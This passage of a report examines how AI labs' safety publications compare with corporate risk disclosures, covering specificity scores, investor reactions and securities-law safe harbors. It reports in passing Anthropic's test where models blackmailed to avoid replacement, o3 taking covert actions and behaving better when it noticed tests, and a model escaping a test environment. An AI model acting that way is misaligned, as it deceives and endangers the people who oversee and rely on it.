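Anthropic had already described the blackmail in the system card for its Claude 4 models. Willison observed in *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post about the study, that the story attracted a lot of media attention and that Anthropic's follow-up emphasised that other companies' models also resorted to blackmail. This information is useful, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because it turns an embarrassing fault in one product into a problem for the whole industry.

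In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. A scheming model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The researchers looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time. After the researchers trained it to reason about rules against deception before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%.

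Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro covers severe dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company imagines scenarios in which the model meaningfully helps an attacker and estimates the harm that could follow, drawing on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. It calls these estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data, but uses them to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention.

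For comparison, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote two generic statements from Meta's annual report. Meta warned that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services", and that it might not know or control what other people did with the technology.

The table shows a hand count for Meta's two statements and for three sentences from each of two lab publications. The Anthropic sentences open the study's highlights, as reprinted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, and the Google DeepMind sentences introduce its work on weapons. The word counts include filler words. The count in the last column also includes the names of AI models and plain numbers.

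| Passage | Words | Entities | Specificity | Generous rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on how it tested the models | 77 | 0 | 0 ÷ 77 = 0 | 1 ÷ 77 = 0.013 |
| Google DeepMind, on how it assesses weapons risks | 74 | 0 | 0 ÷ 74 = 0 | 1 ÷ 74 = 0.014 |
| Meta, on the risks of AI | 58 | 0 | 0 ÷ 58 = 0 | 0 ÷ 58 = 0 |

Under the original formula, both labs' passages get the same low specificity score as Meta's boilerplate. Passages of this length would contain three or four specific terms at the median rate for US annual reports. Yet Anthropic's sentences include how many models it tested, what the models could do and what might provoke them, while Meta's could appear in almost any company's filing.

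One reason for this odd result is that the formula was designed for investors. Its seven categories do not include products, so "Gemini 3 Pro" does not count, and neither does the "16" in Anthropic's "16 leading models". Software might also make mistakes a person would not, such as reading "Claude" as a first name. The generous rule fixes some of this, but each lab then leads Meta by only one entity, which is too little to mean anything.

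The choice of passage matters even more. The lab sentences in the table all describe methods, and sentences that report results score much higher. "Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs" has one percentage in nine words, so it scores 0.11. "Training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%" has two in eleven words, so it scores 0.18. Both sentences are summaries, not the labs' own wording, but any sentence reporting the same results would need the same figures. A fair comparison between labs would have to use whole documents, or at least the same kind of section from each.

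### Four questions that the score leaves out

A high score would not prove that a paper informs the public either, because the paper can describe an artificial test precisely but include little about the product people use. The 96% figure comes from a scenario that Anthropic's researchers built to provoke bad behaviour, so it does not measure how often Claude would threaten employees at a business that uses it. A lab could also raise its score by adding dates and its partners' names, without revealing anything more about its models.

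Four further questions help show whether a disclosure is informative: which model it concerns, how often the problem occurred, in what setting, and what the lab did about it. The table applies these questions to the three lab publications and Meta's statements. For Google DeepMind, it covers only the weapons passage.

| | Which model? | How often? | In what setting? | What did the company do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
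| Anthropic's blackmail test | 16 models from several developers | Up to 96% of runs | Invented companies | Warned businesses that plan to use AI agents |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research's scheming study | Mainly o3 | 13% before training, 0.4% after | Tests designed to reveal covert actions | Trained the model to avoid them |
| Google DeepMind on weapons | Gemini 3 Pro | No figure | Imagined attacks | Ranked the scenarios by likely harm |
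| Meta on AI | None named | No figure | None given | Nothing mentioned |

These questions separate the labs from Meta much more clearly than the specificity score does, and they also show differences between the labs' publications. OpenAI and Apollo Research report a remedy and measure how well it worked, though a customer would still want to know whether the o3 on sale had received the same training. Google DeepMind's passage has no failure rate, partly because it is about disasters that have not happened.

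The setting is the hardest of the four to judge, since an artificial test can overstate or understate the danger. Anthropic's scenarios may overstate it, because the models misbehaved when harmful acts were the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals, and real employees usually have other options. Fortune reported at the time that current models were not in a position to act out such scenarios, although future agents might be. But OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models often recognised they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the rates in that study may be too low.

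The Portland manufacturer was specific on similar points in its warning about contaminated soil. It identified the site, gave a figure for the expected cost, said that the pollution had spread to neighbouring land, and described the clean-up. An equally specific AI lab would name the model version customers were using, report how many real conversations it checked and how many showed the fault, and say when it fixed the fault.

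## How investors and other readers react

A specific disclosure helps the public only if people read it and think differently afterwards. Researchers can sometimes see this in investors, who tend to buy or sell a company's shares when they change their minds about it. To study other readers, they run experiments in which people judge a company after reading different versions of a warning.

### How an event study works

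An event study tests whether a share price moved abnormally in the days around an announcement. Shares move every day for unrelated reasons, so researchers first estimate how far they would have moved anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

A share's abnormal return is its actual return minus its expected return, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of these differences over a few days. Researchers often estimate the expected return from how closely the shares followed the market in the past. For example, if a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises 1% on the day the company files its annual report, the expected return for that day is about 1.2%.

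| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.4% | +0.2% |
| Tuesday | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.2% | −3.0% |
| Wednesday | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Total | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.2% | −3.0% |

The shares lost 4.2% in three days, but the falling market accounts for 1.2 points of this, so the cumulative abnormal return is −3.0%.

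The sign of the return shows whether investors took the report as good or bad news, and its absolute size shows how much they changed their minds. If one company's report produced a return of −3.0% and another's produced +3.0%, the average return would be zero, as though investors had ignored both reports, but the average absolute return would be 3.0%.

Disclosing a risk factor can lower a company's share price by revealing that the company is riskier than investors thought, or raise it by clearing up doubts about a risk they already suspected. Hope and colleagues, who devised the specificity formula, therefore measured the size of the price reaction regardless of direction.

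Ordinary noise makes absolute returns positive even if nobody reads the filing. In Hope and colleagues' sample, the average absolute return was 4% in the three days around an annual report and 6% around an earnings announcement. Most of that 4% probably has nothing to do with risk factors, so researchers have to compare filings, for example to see whether prices move more when the risk factors are specific.

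### Do investors react to risk factors?

Early studies measured how much risk companies disclosed. According to Hope and colleagues, Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences containing words about uncertainty. When a company used more of these sentences than the year before, investors traded its shares more heavily in the three days around the filing, and the price was more volatile afterwards.

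Campbell and colleagues (2014) counted risk-related words in the risk factor section. Companies that used more of them later had more volatile shares, even after the researchers adjusted for past volatility. The topics also matched the risks companies faced. For instance, companies with a lot of debt wrote more about debt.

The link between risk factors and later volatility shows that risk factors contain some accurate information about a company, but the link could exist even if nobody read them. Heavier trading around the filing date is better evidence that people read them.

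Hope and colleagues studied 14,865 annual reports and found that share prices moved more when the risk factors were more specific. This held after they adjusted for many other factors, including report length, company size and the market's reaction to the company's earnings.

The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity, or roughly three more details per hundred words, was associated with an extra price move of 0.08 percentage points, which is $8 million for a company worth $10 billion. Trading volume was also about 2% higher, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Sums of money and dates mattered most, while names of people, places and organisations had no clear effect.

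The researchers also tested whether companies that write specifically are simply the kind whose shares react strongly to any annual report. A company's specificity score from 2006 did not predict reactions to its annual reports from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk factors in them. This makes a lasting trait of the companies a less likely explanation.

The effect on prices and trading volume appeared only among companies that reported no research spending, so it may not apply to AI labs, which spend heavily on research. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant only for trading volume, so specific warnings may move the prices of research-heavy companies too.

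Hope and colleagues also studied professional analysts. Since 2007, the bank Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to give expected, optimistic and pessimistic valuations for a share. In the sample, the spread between the optimistic and pessimistic valuations averaged 63% of the expected one, as it would if an analyst expected $100 but thought $70 and $133 were possible. An analyst who understands a company's risks should give a wide spread when the price is likely to end up far from the expected value, and a narrow one otherwise.

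Across 627 cases, the analysts managed this only for companies with highly specific risk factors. For these companies, their spreads were also about three percentage points narrower, and their expected values were closer to the price a year later. This is perhaps the most useful result in the paper, because it concerns whether readers judged the risk well, which cannot be determined from a price move alone. However, the sample came from a single bank, and companies that can be specific about their risks may also be easier to analyse.

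### Why the evidence seems to conflict

Later research is less encouraging. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that share, option and bond prices reacted much less to unexpected risk disclosures in 2009 to 2014 than in 2006 to 2008. The disclosures also became a worse guide to a company's risk of bankruptcy, as estimated from its accounts.

Beatty and colleagues found that the decline came from investors reacting less to new warnings, not from companies repeating old ones. A likely reason is that companies responded to the financial crisis by adding warnings about remote dangers, so a new risk factor no longer meant that something had changed.

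This doesn't contradict the findings of Hope and colleagues, who studied reports from 2006 to 2011, spanning both periods. Beatty and colleagues measured how strongly markets reacted to risk disclosures in general, while Hope and colleagues compared specific disclosures with vague ones. Specific warnings could still draw a stronger reaction than vague ones while the average warning lost its value. Hope and colleagues' data stop too early to show whether that advantage lasted.

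A weak reaction can also mean that investors missed something important. *The information content of risk factor disclosures* (2015) found that companies that updated their risk factors in a quarterly report had lower abnormal returns around the filing than companies that did not, and later had worse earnings surprises. The updates contained bad news that investors only partly understood when they were filed.

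*Risk Factor Disclosures* (Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon, 2023) finds that investors react only partly at first to updated risk disclosures. Companies that issued updates continued to have lower abnormal returns after the initial reaction, mostly when the updates were important but vague about how the risk would affect the business. Analysts also underreacted to these updates. Vague wording may therefore delay the reaction to bad news without preventing it, which could benefit a company that is about to sell shares.

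Credit markets provide another measure of how investors react to the same disclosures. A credit default swap is a form of insurance against a company failing to pay its debts. Its price, called the spread, rises when investors think default is more likely or are less sure how likely it is. Chiu, Guan and Kim studied 7,504 quarterly observations of companies between 2003 and 2007 in *The Effect of Risk Factor Disclosures on the Pricing of Credit Default Swaps* (2017). Spreads fell after companies began to include risk factors in their periodic reports, but tended to rise when a company's risk section grew longer or used more risk words.

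These results fit together if disclosure has two effects. Investors charge a company less when they know more about it, but more when what they learn is bad. Spreads fell more when the disclosures contained more new information, for example at companies that had not voluntarily described their risks before the rule. The researchers also used Canadian companies as a comparison group, in case spreads were falling for other reasons. They admit they could not completely separate the two effects.

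Publishing a fault could lower an AI lab's borrowing costs, even though the fault is bad news, but only if investors believed the lab was telling them most of what it knew.

### When a disclosed risk comes true

Jiang and colleagues (2026), cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk. This is the expected result if warnings inform investors, because a later incident should then surprise them less. The finding comes from a four-page magazine article, so it deserves less weight than a full study would.

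The finding has at least two explanations. Investors may have learned from the warning and lowered the share price in advance, or the warning may have protected the company, for instance because customers forgave it more readily or investors expected it to do better in court.

Suppose a share is worth $100 if no incident occurs and $10 less if one does. Investors think the chance of an incident is 20%, so they pay $98. A warning that informs them might raise their estimate to 50%. A warning that protects the company might instead leave their estimate at 20% but halve the loss from an incident to $5.

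| | Price before any warning | Price after the warning | Price after the incident | Fall at the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives no warning | $98 | – | $90 | $8 |
| The warning informs investors | $98 | $95 | $90 | $5 |
| The warning cushions the company | $98 | $99 | $95 | $4 |

Warnings that inform investors and warnings that shield the company both make the share price fall less when an incident happens, so the finding by Jiang and colleagues doesn't distinguish between them. The price change on the day of the warning could, because the price falls if investors learn that an incident is more likely and rises slightly if they think the company has protected itself.

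Evidence on this is limited. In *Does AI bring value to firms?*, Wang and Yen found that investors positively value the AI risk factors in annual reports, and they interpret this as approval of companies that are aware of their risks. The disclosures therefore seem to protect companies more than they give investors early warning of bad news. But they might still give investors useful good news, if companies that discuss AI risks really do manage them better.

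Companies that disclose AI risks may also differ from those that don't. If they are mostly large technology companies, a typical incident would cost them little compared with their revenue, and their share prices would barely move whatever they had disclosed. A convincing study would compare similar incidents at companies of similar size.

The size of investors' reaction to AI incidents is uncertain. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reported an average abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents, but it covered only five US companies. In a sample that small, one bad case can dominate the average. A bank that loses a fifth of its value also usually has other problems, which may explain part of the loss.

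### What share prices show about AI labs

No sound event study of the labs' self-critical publications seems to exist. The closest research is about AI risks in general, and most of it does not involve disclosures by labs.

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied how the shares of US companies outside the technology industry performed when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They grouped the companies by existing ESG scores, which rate how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the worst-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, and the best-rated fifth had about +1.0%.

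Ceccarelli and Wang think that ChatGPT made investors more aware of dangers such as data breaches and discrimination lawsuits. The gap between well-rated and badly rated companies was wider among those more exposed to AI, and it was mainly related to the social part of the ratings, especially privacy and data security. Analysts did not revise their earnings forecasts differently for the two groups, but options that pay out after a very large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for companies with worse social ratings. Investors therefore seem to have worried more about rare disasters than about ordinary profits.

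Other news in those two weeks could also have hurt badly rated companies. Ceccarelli and Wang therefore repeated the test for November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. His removal revealed little about what AI could do but raised doubts about how safely companies were developing it. Badly rated companies again did worse, particularly those exposed to AI.

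Investors also seem to distinguish between kinds of AI risk. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles into themes and tested whether companies whose shares were sensitive to each theme earned different returns. The results differed across four themes: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. None of the four covers AI models misbehaving on their own, which is the danger that Anthropic's sabotage report and many of the labs' papers address.

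News from the labs can move other companies' shares. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economic consultancy Brattle, describes how shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information and software, fell after Anthropic announced a product for legal work. Brattle is concerned that such spillovers can distort estimates of abnormal returns. If a lab's news also affects the companies that researchers use for comparison, the expected return will be wrong.

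This was a product launch rather than a self-critical publication, but it shows why investors' reactions to a lab's warnings are hard to interpret. Suppose a lab reports that its model can break into well-defended networks. Shares in cybersecurity companies might rise because customers will need more protection, or fall because the model could do some of those companies' work. Neither reaction would show whether investors thought the lab had been candid.

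Journalists often attribute price moves to AI news without any such test. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a fictional scenario from Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, had partly caused a market dip that February. In the scenario, AI agents replace huge numbers of office workers by 2028. The explanation may be right, but journalists tend to look for explanations only after prices have moved, and they rarely write about frightening blog posts that appear when prices are steady.

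### How to test the labs' publications

The biggest obstacle to measuring investors' reactions is that labs have mostly been private companies. Allmendinger and colleagues had to leave private labs out of their study of securities filings, although OpenAI was involved in more recorded AI incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Some investors trade shares in private labs, but too irregularly for researchers to measure a reaction within a particular three-day window.

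Shares in a lab's listed backers trade every day, but a stake in the lab may be a small part of a backer's value. Suppose the stake is 2% of that value and a damaging report lowers the lab's value by 10%. The backer's shares should then fall by 0.2%. If the shares' unexplained movement is typically 1.5% a day, over three days it is typically 1.5% × √3, or about 2.6%. To distinguish an average effect of 0.2% from this noise at the usual standard of two standard errors, researchers would need (2 × 2.6 ÷ 0.2)², or 676, such reports. The labs have published far fewer risk reports than that.

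Anthropic's own shares would provide a much better test once they have traded long enough for researchers to estimate how their price normally moves. Even then, the first results would be tentative, because the company publishes only a few risk reports a year.

Labs usually publish system cards on the day they release a model, so a price move would combine reactions to the faults and to the product. Risk reports, research papers and incident accounts that appear on their own are better to study. Researchers would also have to find out when the news first came out. A study of OpenAI's technical account of the Hugging Face hack, for example, would miss most of the reaction, because the news had broken weeks earlier.

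A sound study could proceed as follows:

1. List every publication of the chosen kind, including those that attracted no attention, with the time each became public.
2. Ask readers who have not seen the share prices to rate how serious the reported faults are and, separately, how powerful the model appears.
3. Choose the shares and the number of days before looking at any returns.
4. Measure signed returns, absolute returns and trading volume, and compare them with ordinary days and with publications that contain no bad news.
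5. Follow the shares for several months, in case investors underreact to vague warnings.

The separate ratings matter most because they would help distinguish information from promotion. If a lab's shares rose after reports of frightening capabilities but not after reports of embarrassing mistakes, that would be some evidence of promotion. If share prices moved more after specific reports, up on good news and down on bad, investors were probably learning from them. A lack of reaction would be harder to interpret, since readers might have learned nothing, already known what the report said, or missed the point.

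### What experiments show about readers

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can change one feature of a text and keep the rest the same. Their results suggest that specific warnings do not always make readers more worried.

*How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, published in *Management Science*, found that specific wording made people more willing to invest when a risk factor focused on the causes of a danger, but less willing when it focused on the consequences. The researchers attribute this to how knowable the risk feels. Details about causes give readers the sense that somebody could understand and predict the problem, while details about consequences weaken that sense.

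A lab can describe almost any fault by its cause or by the harm it did. It could explain that attackers hid instructions in emails and the model followed them, or it could report how many people's private messages leaked and how the leak harmed them. If the result applies to labs, explaining the cause would reassure readers more. Labs' research papers discuss causes at length because researchers want to understand and fix the fault, so the papers may reassure readers without anyone intending it.

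*Fruitless effort?* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on non-professional investors. In one, people read a specific account of how a company manages its risks, a generic account, or none. The specific account led to more favourable judgements than no account, while the generic one made almost no difference. The other experiment confirmed that the specific account's extra length did not explain its effect.

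So boilerplate may do little to win over ordinary readers, whatever its value in court. A lab that wants to look responsible has reason to describe its safeguards in detail, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did in their study of covert actions. But a lab can do that even if the safeguards don't work well. In both papers, the researchers measured how people judged an investment, not how accurately they understood the risk.

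Psychologists have also studied people who confess a fault before somebody else reveals it, a tactic they call "stealing thunder". Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) gave mock jurors different versions of a trial. Damaging evidence did less harm to a side that raised it first than to one that left it to the opponent. Jurors seemed to find a side more credible when it raised the evidence itself.

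Jurors in both versions heard the damaging fact, so the confession made them more lenient without telling them more about it. This gives a lab a respectable but also selfish reason to publish its own bad news. Confessing works best when the lab discloses the news before anyone else does. OpenAI could not fully benefit in July 2026 because Hugging Face had already revealed the hack.

Candour can even leave readers worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this conflict of interest than when it stayed secret. The people they advised allowed for the conflict, but not enough, so their estimates got worse.

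The advisers may have exaggerated because they felt the disclosure entitled them to, or because they wanted to offset the scepticism they expected. Either could happen at a lab that admits it has a commercial interest in rating its own risks as low. The parallel is much weaker when a lab reports a fault in a model, because readers learn something about the model from its failure rate, whereas people learned nothing about the coins from the advisers' disclosure of a motive.

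No published experiment seems to test whether AI labs' own warnings leave readers better informed. Such an experiment could ask people to guess how often o3 invented answers in OpenAI's test of questions about public figures, give them a passage from the system card to read, and ask them to guess again a week later. The true figure was 33%, so someone whose guess moved from 10% to 30% would have learned something, whether they trusted OpenAI more or less afterwards. Surveys of trust would not be enough, because someone who still guessed 10% could trust OpenAI more without being better informed.

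Such an experiment should also test news stories about the same findings, because many more people will see a headline that Claude could help with "heinous crimes" than will read a risk report of almost two hundred pages. Researchers could give one group the headline, another the full article and a third the relevant pages of the report. They could then ask each group how often the model gave such help and under what conditions.

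## Whether disclosure protects a company in court

US law lets listed companies use warnings to defend their forecasts against investor lawsuits, and in some cases the wording of a warning decides whether the lawsuit goes any further. Warnings give much weaker protection to a company that has misdescribed something that already happened, and none against claims by people injured by its product.

### How a warning defeats an investor's claim

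When a company's forecast turns out wrong, shareholders who lost money may sue, claiming it was fraudulent. In the 1990s Congress worried that such lawsuits discouraged managers from sharing their forecasts with investors. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 therefore created a safe harbor, which shields a company's forecasts from investor lawsuits if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings.

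Suppose a listed chip designer announces that it expects sales to grow by 30% next year. Its annual report warns that a single factory makes all its chips and that an interruption there would reduce sales. The factory floods, sales fall and the share price drops. A shareholder sues, claiming that the forecast was misleading. Under the safe harbor in the U.S. Code, the company can respond in four steps:

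1. It shows that the statement was a forecast. The law covers projections of revenue and earnings, management's plans, statements about future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these.
2. It shows that it identified the statement as a forecast, for example with a note explaining that words such as "expect" refer to the future.
3. It points to a warning that accompanied the forecast and named important factors that could make the result different.
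4. It asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge has to consider the warning at this early stage, as long as nobody seriously disputes what it said.

If the judge finds the warning meaningful, the judge usually rejects the claim without examining what the managers believed. The company also avoids discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which it would have to hand over internal emails and documents.

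A company with a poor warning can still win, because the shareholder would have to prove that an executive who made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading.

The warning can appear in a separate document from the forecast. Courts have interpreted "accompanied by" loosely, so companies can write their risk factors once, in the Form 10-K, and refer to them in press releases. An executive on a conference call can direct listeners to the same document, so one list can protect a year of forecasts.

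### What "meaningful" is supposed to mean

Congress did not define a meaningful warning. According to *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014), the congressional report on the act asked for "substantive information" about factors that could realistically change the result, and said that boilerplate would not be enough. Courts have since rejected warnings that were "cursory", that were too cryptic for an average investor, or that stayed the same while the company's risks changed.

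But a company doesn't have to predict the exact problem that makes its forecast wrong. If the chip designer had warned about fires and shortages and then suffered a flood, it would not automatically lose its protection.

If judges followed the congressional report closely, they would favour the specific warnings that seem to help investors, and companies that gave vague warnings would lose more often.

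### What judges and the SEC accept

Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, found that judges were less likely to reject risk factor disclosures that were long and unspecific. They also found that the SEC, which reviews companies' filings and writes to them about shortcomings, was less likely to challenge disclosures with standardised wording.

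The researchers read more than 500 judicial opinions, published between 1996 and 2015, on companies' requests to dismiss suits over their forecasts. In over 80% of them, the judge explicitly ruled on the warnings. Judges who accepted a warning most often said it told investors about risks that could change the result, while those who rejected one most often said it left out an important risk.

This way of judging favours broad language. A warning that "a supplier may fail us" covers more than a warning about one named factory, because it applies to every supplier the company has.

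Some judges also seem to have used shortcuts. One dismissed a suit against Motorola and called the company's risk factors "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". Another accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had already approved.

The statistical tests required companies with a separate risk factor section, so the researchers used rulings from 2006 onwards, which left 144 lawsuits and 231 annual reports. They measured specificity with Hope and colleagues' formula and compared each company's score with its most similar competitor's. For the SEC tests, they used 33,725 annual observations of companies, including 1,607 in which the SEC had sent a letter about risk factors.

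The effect sizes below come from Cazier, McMullin and Treu's 2018 draft of the study. Each figure compares a company at the 25th percentile for that feature with one at the 75th.

| Feature of the risk factors | Chance that a judge rules them inadequate | Chance that the SEC sends a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 7.6% lower | No clear difference |
| Less specific | 13.7% lower | No clear difference |
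| More wording shared with the industry | No clear difference | 0.5% lower |

These are probably percentage points, since the researchers calculated them as changes in a probability. If so, the effect in court is fairly large. The SEC sent letters in fewer than 5% of the observations, so a drop of half a point would mean about 10% fewer letters.

When the SEC does write to a company, its most common complaint is a lack of specificity, based on a random sample of 200 comment letters. It asked for an extra risk factor in 57 of the letters and for the removal of one in only seven. The draft's explanation is that SEC staff specialise by industry and come to regard their industry's usual wording as adequate, so they are less likely to question a company that sounds like its competitors. Using wording common across all industries did not make a company less likely to be questioned.

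Companies appear to learn from these decisions. Cazier and colleagues found that when a judge accepts a company's risk factors, others in the industry borrow the wording more often. Court rulings on risk factors also prompt competitors to lengthen their own. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of risk factors and comment letters, which lets it estimate whether the SEC will contact a client.

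The result on specificity came mainly from names of people, places and organisations, not from the sums and dates that Hope and colleagues found mattered most to investors. Together, these findings suggest that a company could give investors the details they use most with little legal risk. But neither study tested this directly, and the court sample is small.

The sample also leaves out companies that nobody sued and cases in which the judge never ruled on the warning. If specific warnings deter lawyers from bringing weak cases, the companies that issued them and were still sued would face mostly strong cases. Judges would then reject their warnings more often, even though specific warnings had helped such companies overall.

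The researchers also acknowledge that vague risk factors might be better in some way they did not measure. The effect of length became statistically weaker once they accounted for the topics each company discussed, so some of the benefit of a long list may come from covering more dangers.

### How the threat of lawsuits changes warnings

Nelson and Pritchard studied whether companies write better warnings when they are more likely to be sued. From 1996 to 2010, they followed 181 companies at high risk of shareholder lawsuits and 112 at low risk. For most of this period, the safe harbor gave companies a legal reason to include risk factors in their annual reports, but the SEC did not yet require them.

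They looked at the length of the risk factors, how readable they were, and how much of the text companies had copied from the previous year. The measure of copying is:

resemblance = three-word phrases in both texts ÷ three-word phrases in either text

"Sales may fall sharply" contains two three-word phrases, "sales may fall" and "may fall sharply". If the company writes "sales may fall slightly" the next year, the two texts share one of their three distinct phrases, so the similarity score is 0.33.

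When risk factors were voluntary, the high-risk companies wrote more, revised more and used more readable language. Over the whole period, their median resemblance score was about 0.61, compared with 0.77 for low-risk companies. Both scores are far above the 0.01 or 0.02, approximately, that the risk factors of two different companies typically scored.

High-risk companies' warnings were also more informative. When such a company wrote more than its other characteristics would predict, its shares tended to be more volatile over the following year. This was not true of low-risk companies while disclosure was voluntary.

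After the SEC began requiring companies to disclose risk factors in 2005, the two groups' warnings became about equally informative. This seems to be mainly because the low-risk companies improved. Their median risk section had never exceeded 600 words before the rule and grew sharply afterwards. High-risk companies still wrote more than twice as much, with a median of 6,602 words in 2010, up from 265 in 1996. So fear of lawsuits continued to affect length but no longer predicted which companies wrote the more useful warnings.

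The finding that companies worried about lawsuits wrote better warnings can be consistent with the finding that judges favour vague ones. Both studies find that longer warnings help, but otherwise they measure different things. A company can revise its risk factors every year and write them in plain English while keeping them vague, for example by not naming its suppliers.

The 2005 rule also had an effect the SEC had not intended. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, compared companies that had already published risk factors with those that started because of the rule. The new disclosers became more willing to make qualitative forward-looking statements, especially positive ones. The increase was larger where managers thought they had more to gain from the safe harbor.

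Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that managers felt safer from lawsuits, and found that investors were better informed as a result. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where two of the researchers work, is more critical of companies in its summary of the study (HKUST 2022). It says companies write risk factors in a way that exploits the legal benefits, which leads to long, seemingly boilerplate passages.

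### Warning about something that has already happened

The safe harbor protects forecasts, so it does not excuse a false statement about the past or present. A risk factor can amount to such a statement. If a company knows that hackers have stolen its data but warns only that they could, investors may conclude that no theft has happened.

Facebook's shareholders made this argument about its annual report for 2016. The company had warned that people might improperly obtain or misuse its users' data, and that this could harm its business. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. The scale of the misuse became public in 2018, and the share price fell.

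In October 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, allowed part of the shareholders' lawsuit to continue. The majority held that describing the misuse as purely hypothetical could mislead investors, even if Facebook did not yet know how much harm would follow. One judge disagreed, reasoning that the shareholders had not shown that the misuse was already hurting Facebook's business when it filed the report.

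Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, asking whether a company has to mention a past event that poses no known risk of future harm to the business. The justices heard the case in November 2024 and dismissed it later that month without answering the question, which left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place.

That decision addressed whether the shareholders had a plausible case, not whether Facebook had committed fraud. The SEC had separately accused the company of presenting the misuse as hypothetical, and Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle without admitting or denying the charge.

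Courts elsewhere have been more lenient. In a 2015 case against Yum! Brands, the restaurant company, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that investors would not infer much about a company's current state from a warning about future harm. A company's legal exposure may therefore depend on where its shareholders sue, and most of the leading US labs are based in California.

The Ninth Circuit had already taken a similar position in 2021, in a case against Alphabet. Google had discovered a software fault that exposed users' private data on its social network, Google+. According to the shareholders, an internal memo warned that disclosing the fault would attract regulators' attention. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court let the main claims proceed, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle.

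AI companies could easily make the same mistake. After the hack of Hugging Face in July 2026, a listed company in OpenAI's position could not safely tell investors only that its models "might" escape a test environment. Publishing an account of the incident would help, because shareholders can hardly claim that a company hid something it had prominently published. This is probably the clearest legal benefit a listed lab would get from candid incident reports. A vague report, or one that contradicted the lab's filings, would help little.

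Companies may soon have somewhat more freedom to omit information from their disclosures. Corso (2026), in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*, reported that the SEC's chairman had suggested protecting companies that do not report how highly publicised events affect their business. It is unclear whether such a rule would have helped Facebook, because the Guardian had reported some of the misuse in 2015 but few people knew how extensive it was.

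### Where the protection stops for AI labs

The safe harbor covers only companies that already have to file reports with the SEC. Alphabet and Meta qualify, but a lab that has never sold shares to the public normally does not. Congress also excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The same exclusion appears in the law on share offerings, the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*. Anthropic could not rely on the safe harbor for forecasts in its first prospectus, but it could for later forecasts once it was listed and filing reports.

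This leaves a company exposed during a public offering, when it has a lot to lose. People who buy shares in the offering can sue over a false prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

Companies in this position can use the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which judges developed before 1995. Under it, a forecast with adequate warnings does not mislead a reasonable investor in any important way. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the US law firm Venable, notes that private companies can use the doctrine too. The exact standard differs between courts, but warnings that satisfy the safe harbor will almost certainly satisfy the doctrine.

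Most of what labs publish about their models' faults would not count as a forecast. The statement that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, for example, describes a past test. A promise to strengthen safeguards next year could count, since the law covers management's plans for products. A rating such as "very low" catastrophic risk is harder to classify because it concerns the future but is neither a plan nor a financial projection.

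The law also covers outside reviewers hired by a company when they assess its forecasts. A group such as METR might therefore receive some protection for reviewing a listed lab's plans, but not for reporting that a model misbehaved in a test.

The safe harbor's largest gap is that it applies only to private lawsuits under federal securities law. It does not protect a company from cases brought by the SEC or a state attorney general, or from claims by people who were injured or customers who feel deceived.

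| Who sues, and over what | Does the safe harbor apply? | What a published warning could do |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder of a listed lab, over a forecast | Yes | End the case early |
| Shareholder of a listed lab, over a hidden incident | No | Help, if it revealed the incident |
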